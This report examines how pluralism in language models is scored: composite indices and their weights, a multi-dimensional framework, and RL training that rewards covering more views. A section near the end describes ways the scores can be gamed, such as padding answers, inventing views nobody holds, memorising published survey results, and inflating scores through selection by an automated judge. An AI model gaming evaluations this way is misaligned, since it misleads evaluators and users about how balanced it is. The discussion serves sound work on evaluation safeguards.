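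The overall score already combines two scores, with a quarter of the weight on political questions. If those questions counted for 40% or more, o4-mini would rank first of the eight. A developer whose users mostly ask about parenting and work has good reason to use different weights from one whose users want to discuss an election.

### What a combined score would need

Combining matching, coverage and variety into one index would require a common scale, a set of weights and a rule for missing scores. Each of these choices can change the result.

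Suppose System A scores 0.80 on matching and 0.30 on coverage, and System B scores 0.60 and 0.45.

| Weights | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% matching, 50% coverage | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 40% matching, 60% coverage | 0.50 | 0.51 |

System A leads if matching counts for more than about 43% of the total, and System B leads if it counts for less. The data provide no basis for deciding which weights are right.

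These two measures share a scale from 0 to 1, but variety has no fixed maximum. One way to make it comparable is to rescale every measure so that the lowest-scoring system gets 0 and the highest gets 1. The result then depends on which other systems are in the comparison. For example, adding a System C that is worse than A and B on both measures can change which of those two ranks higher. With the measures weighted equally, B beats A by 0.86 to 0.56 if C scores 0.10 on matching and 0.28 on coverage, but A beats B by 0.81 to 0.60 if C scores 0.55 and 0.05. Fixed reference points avoid this problem. For variety, the reference point could be the variety of an equally large sample of answers from people.

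Missing scores are harder to handle. Model 2 has no matching score because it never picks a position. The AIPI has three ways to treat an unknown indicator, which here would mean counting the missing score as 0, leaving it out or counting it as 1. With equal weights on matching and coverage, Model 2 would get 0.50, 1.00 or 1.00 and Model 3 would get 0.67, so their order depends on the rule. None of the rules really fits, because they are for indicators that have a true value nobody has found, and Model 2's match with the residents has no true value.

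Mushkani follows OECD guidance that index makers should disclose their scales and weights and test how sensitive the results are to them. For Systems A and B, such a test would show that the order reverses at 43%, which is more useful for a buyer to know than either total.

### A framework with separate dimensions

A proposal from May 2026, *Coordinates of Capability*, tries to bring the measures into one framework without adding them up. It borrows an approach from psychology in which researchers measure several traits by several methods, to separate differences between subjects from the effects of the test. The framework treats each answer as a point in a space, for example with one axis for economic views and another for social views. Three of its nine metrics bear directly on pluralism:

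- **Position:** the distance between the average of a model's answers and a chosen reference point.
- **Span:** the greatest distance between any two of its answers, after the evaluator drops the most extreme 10%.
- **Coverage:** the share of contested issues on which the model, when asked to argue each side in turn, produces an answer that falls within that side's region both times.

Keeping these apart matters because an evaluator who looked only at a model's span could wrongly judge it pluralistic. The model might give widely spread answers across many subjects but take the same side whenever someone asks about abortion.

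However, the framework can't properly represent an answer that contains several views. Model 2's answer sets out all three positions on car-free streets, but the framework still represents it as a single point, probably near the middle. A chatbot that always argued for expansion with exemptions might be placed at the same point. The coverage metric avoids this by using a separate prompt for each side, but it measures whether a model will argue either side on request, which is closer to Anthropic's paired prompts than to the OvertonScore it adapts. Model 1 could get full marks if it argued for the other side when told to, even though users who gave no such instruction would only hear the case for broad expansion.

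The framework's condition on how an evaluator turns text into points is also too weak. It requires a small change in meaning to move the point only a little, but it doesn't require answers with different meanings to be far apart, so a method that put every answer in the same place would satisfy it. This matters in practice because embeddings can place opposite claims close together, as they did with the two statements about Claude Shannon.

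*Coordinates of Capability* describes its dimensions as independent, but it scores no models, so it has no data to support this. It also classifies span inconsistently, under position in one table and beside coverage in another. Evaluators can use it as a reminder to report position, span and coverage separately, but it isn't yet a tested way to measure them.

### Training a model to cover more views

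The most direct evidence on optimisation comes from *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, in which Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained four small open models to include more views in each answer. The models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Three came from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family.

Their training data consisted of everyday and moral situations, such as playing video games when there is no work to do. Each situation had at least five reference views, which a language model had written and people had reviewed. The models first learned from examples to list views and then summarise them for the reader. They next wrote several answers to each prompt, and a program scored each answer:

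Reward = coverage points (up to 1.5) + distinctness points (up to 0.3) + format points (up to 0.2)

Coverage points depended on the share of reference views that matched a view in the list. An answer that matched three of five views earned 1.2 points, and one that matched four earned the full 1.5. Training then made answers more or less likely according to how they compared with the others in their group:

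Advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The table compares the models before and after training. Only the earlier versions were prompted to give multiple perspectives.

| Model | Coverage of reference views (out of 100) | Coverage on an adapted OvertonBench (out of 1) | Answer quality (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.1 → 43.9 | 0.295 → 0.342 | 3.80 → 4.40 |
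| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.2 → 46.7 | 0.326 → 0.359 | 4.14 → 4.54 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 21.2 → 45.6 | 0.394 → 0.424 | 4.03 → 4.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 → 47.2 | 0.337 → 0.428 | 4.37 → 4.73 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted but not trained this way | 39.2 | 0.441 | 4.58 |

All these scores come from automated judges. The first column comes from a model that tests whether one text implies another, the second from Gemini 2.5 Flash and the third from GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 rated answers for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, and its ratings rose with training. But it also rated answers from the trained Llama model, which has only 3 billion parameters, above its own. It may have favoured the neat structure that the small models had learned. Fu and colleagues say that human checks confirmed the quality ratings, but give no figures.

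### Would people rate the trained models higher?

Coverage rose by 72–115% on the reference views, but by only 8–27% on OvertonBench, where people wrote the views. One reason may be that the trained models had learned what kind of views were on the reference list. The training and test situations came from the same dataset, whose views mostly concern values, rights and duties. For example, a trained model's answer about video games mentions a right to leisure, a right to privacy and a duty to self-care. The prompt for the untrained models suggested historical, technical, ethical, social, economic and future-oriented perspectives, so a model that followed it would have spent much of its answer on points that weren't on the list.

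The advantage also depended on which model did the checking. When Fu and colleagues repeated the evaluation with a different checking model, Modular Pluralism scored 26.0 on situations with ten reference views, slightly above the two trained Qwen2.5 models (24.0 and 25.8).

The gains on OvertonBench depend on a change to the test. The original judge predicts whether a person would feel represented by the whole answer. Fu and colleagues say this often favours answers that take one side over those that present several, so they instead asked the judge whether the answer contained at least one clear perspective that matched the person's opinion. This is a sensible way to measure inclusion, and it supports the earlier suspicion that low OvertonScores partly reflect people's dislike of mixed answers. But the new scores aren't comparable with the human ones, and they don't show whether people would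 feel better represented by the trained models.

The judge is another weak point because it had only each person's written opinion, not their ratings of other answers. In a pilot test by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by an average of 0.94 points on the five-point scale when it had only the opinion, compared with 0.64 when it also had the ratings. Errors of that size could easily change whether a view held by few people counts as covered.

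Some of the gain in inclusion would probably also appear if people judged the answers, because all four models improved on questions and opinions from outside their training data. It is much less certain that people would feel better represented. Researchers could test both by showing OvertonBench participants unlabelled answers from before and after training, and asking whether each answer includes their view and how far it represents them.

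### How each kind of score can be gamed

**Coverage** rewards long lists. When Fu and colleagues removed the points for distinct views, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers kept growing during training. The extra text was largely padding, since the separate check found no more coverage than with the full reward (53.9 against 54.6 on situations with five reference views). Length levelled off when the points were restored.

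Two loopholes remain in the full reward. It does not penalise views that nobody holds, as long as they differ from one another. It also gives full coverage points for 80% of the reference views, so a model that includes eight out of ten gets no more points for adding the other two. If the missing views are the least familiar ones, the reward will not encourage the model to include the views of the minorities who would benefit most from Overton pluralism.

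**Matching** is open to memorisation because major survey results are public. A developer could train a model to reproduce them while it still argued for one side in ordinary conversations. *Coordinates of Capability* cites evidence that models could guess hidden answer options in MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, more than half the time. That result concerns exam questions, but published survey questions are just as easy to include in training data. An evaluator could check for memorisation by comparing a model's match on published and new questions. Choosing at random can also produce a close match. On car-free streets, a chatbot that picked each position a third of the time would be only 0.17 from the residents' split, much closer than Model 1.

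**The AIPI** can be gamed with documents that don't reflect what a developer does, although Mushkani anticipates some of this. An appeals channel earns no points if it works like ordinary customer support, and an independent audit with published findings earns more than a company's own statement. A developer loses no points for disclosing an incident, which removes one reason to hide it. But a company might still earn credit for a well-documented consultation on matters it doesn't care about.

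A developer can also keep its known-only score high by not publishing its weaker practices. In the earlier example of a pillar with eight unknown indicators out of ten, the developer's known-only score was 0.75. If it then publishes an honest account of a mediocre practice and scores 0.5 for it, its known-only score falls to 0.67. Its lower bound, which never falls when a developer publishes more, rises from 0.15 to 0.20.

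Other measures have similar weaknesses. A model can score higher on even-handedness by weakening the better of its two leaflets to match the other, and higher on variety by inventing claims.

### Which safeguards researchers have tested

| Safeguard | What it should prevent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Matching each reference view to a different sentence | One vague sentence earning credit for several views | Without it, training took a 3-billion-parameter model to 39.4 instead of 54.6 |
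| Points for distinct views | Repetition and padding | Answers stopped growing, with no loss of coverage |
| Reporting validity with coverage | Views that nobody holds | Fu and colleagues neither rewarded nor reported validity |
| Human ratings of the final models | Answers that please only an automated judge | Poole-Dayan and colleagues propose this but report no trial |
| Double coding and changes of weights in the AIPI | Scores that depend on one coder or one formula | Mushkani describes both but reports no results |

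The two safeguards with experimental support both concern how a program counts views. They make it harder to earn credit by repetition, but they can't show whether an answer treats a view fairly.

Human ratings could show that, but their timing matters. In the procedure that Poole-Dayan and colleagues propose, an automated judge picks the best four to six versions of a model in each of several rounds, and people rate only the finalists. This procedure favours versions that the judge overrates, even if nobody intends to cheat. Suppose 20 versions all have a true coverage of 0.40, and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. On average, the highest-scoring version will appear to have a coverage of about 0.49.

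A human study at the end would reveal the inflated score, but by then every finalist might share the same flaw. Developers could reduce this risk by having people rate a small sample of answers in each round. Wu and Bodhwani say that checking automated judges against people is particularly important for perspectives the judge represents poorly. A group of raters that included people with uncommon views would therefore be more useful than one drawn in proportion to the population, in which most raters would hold views the judge represents well.
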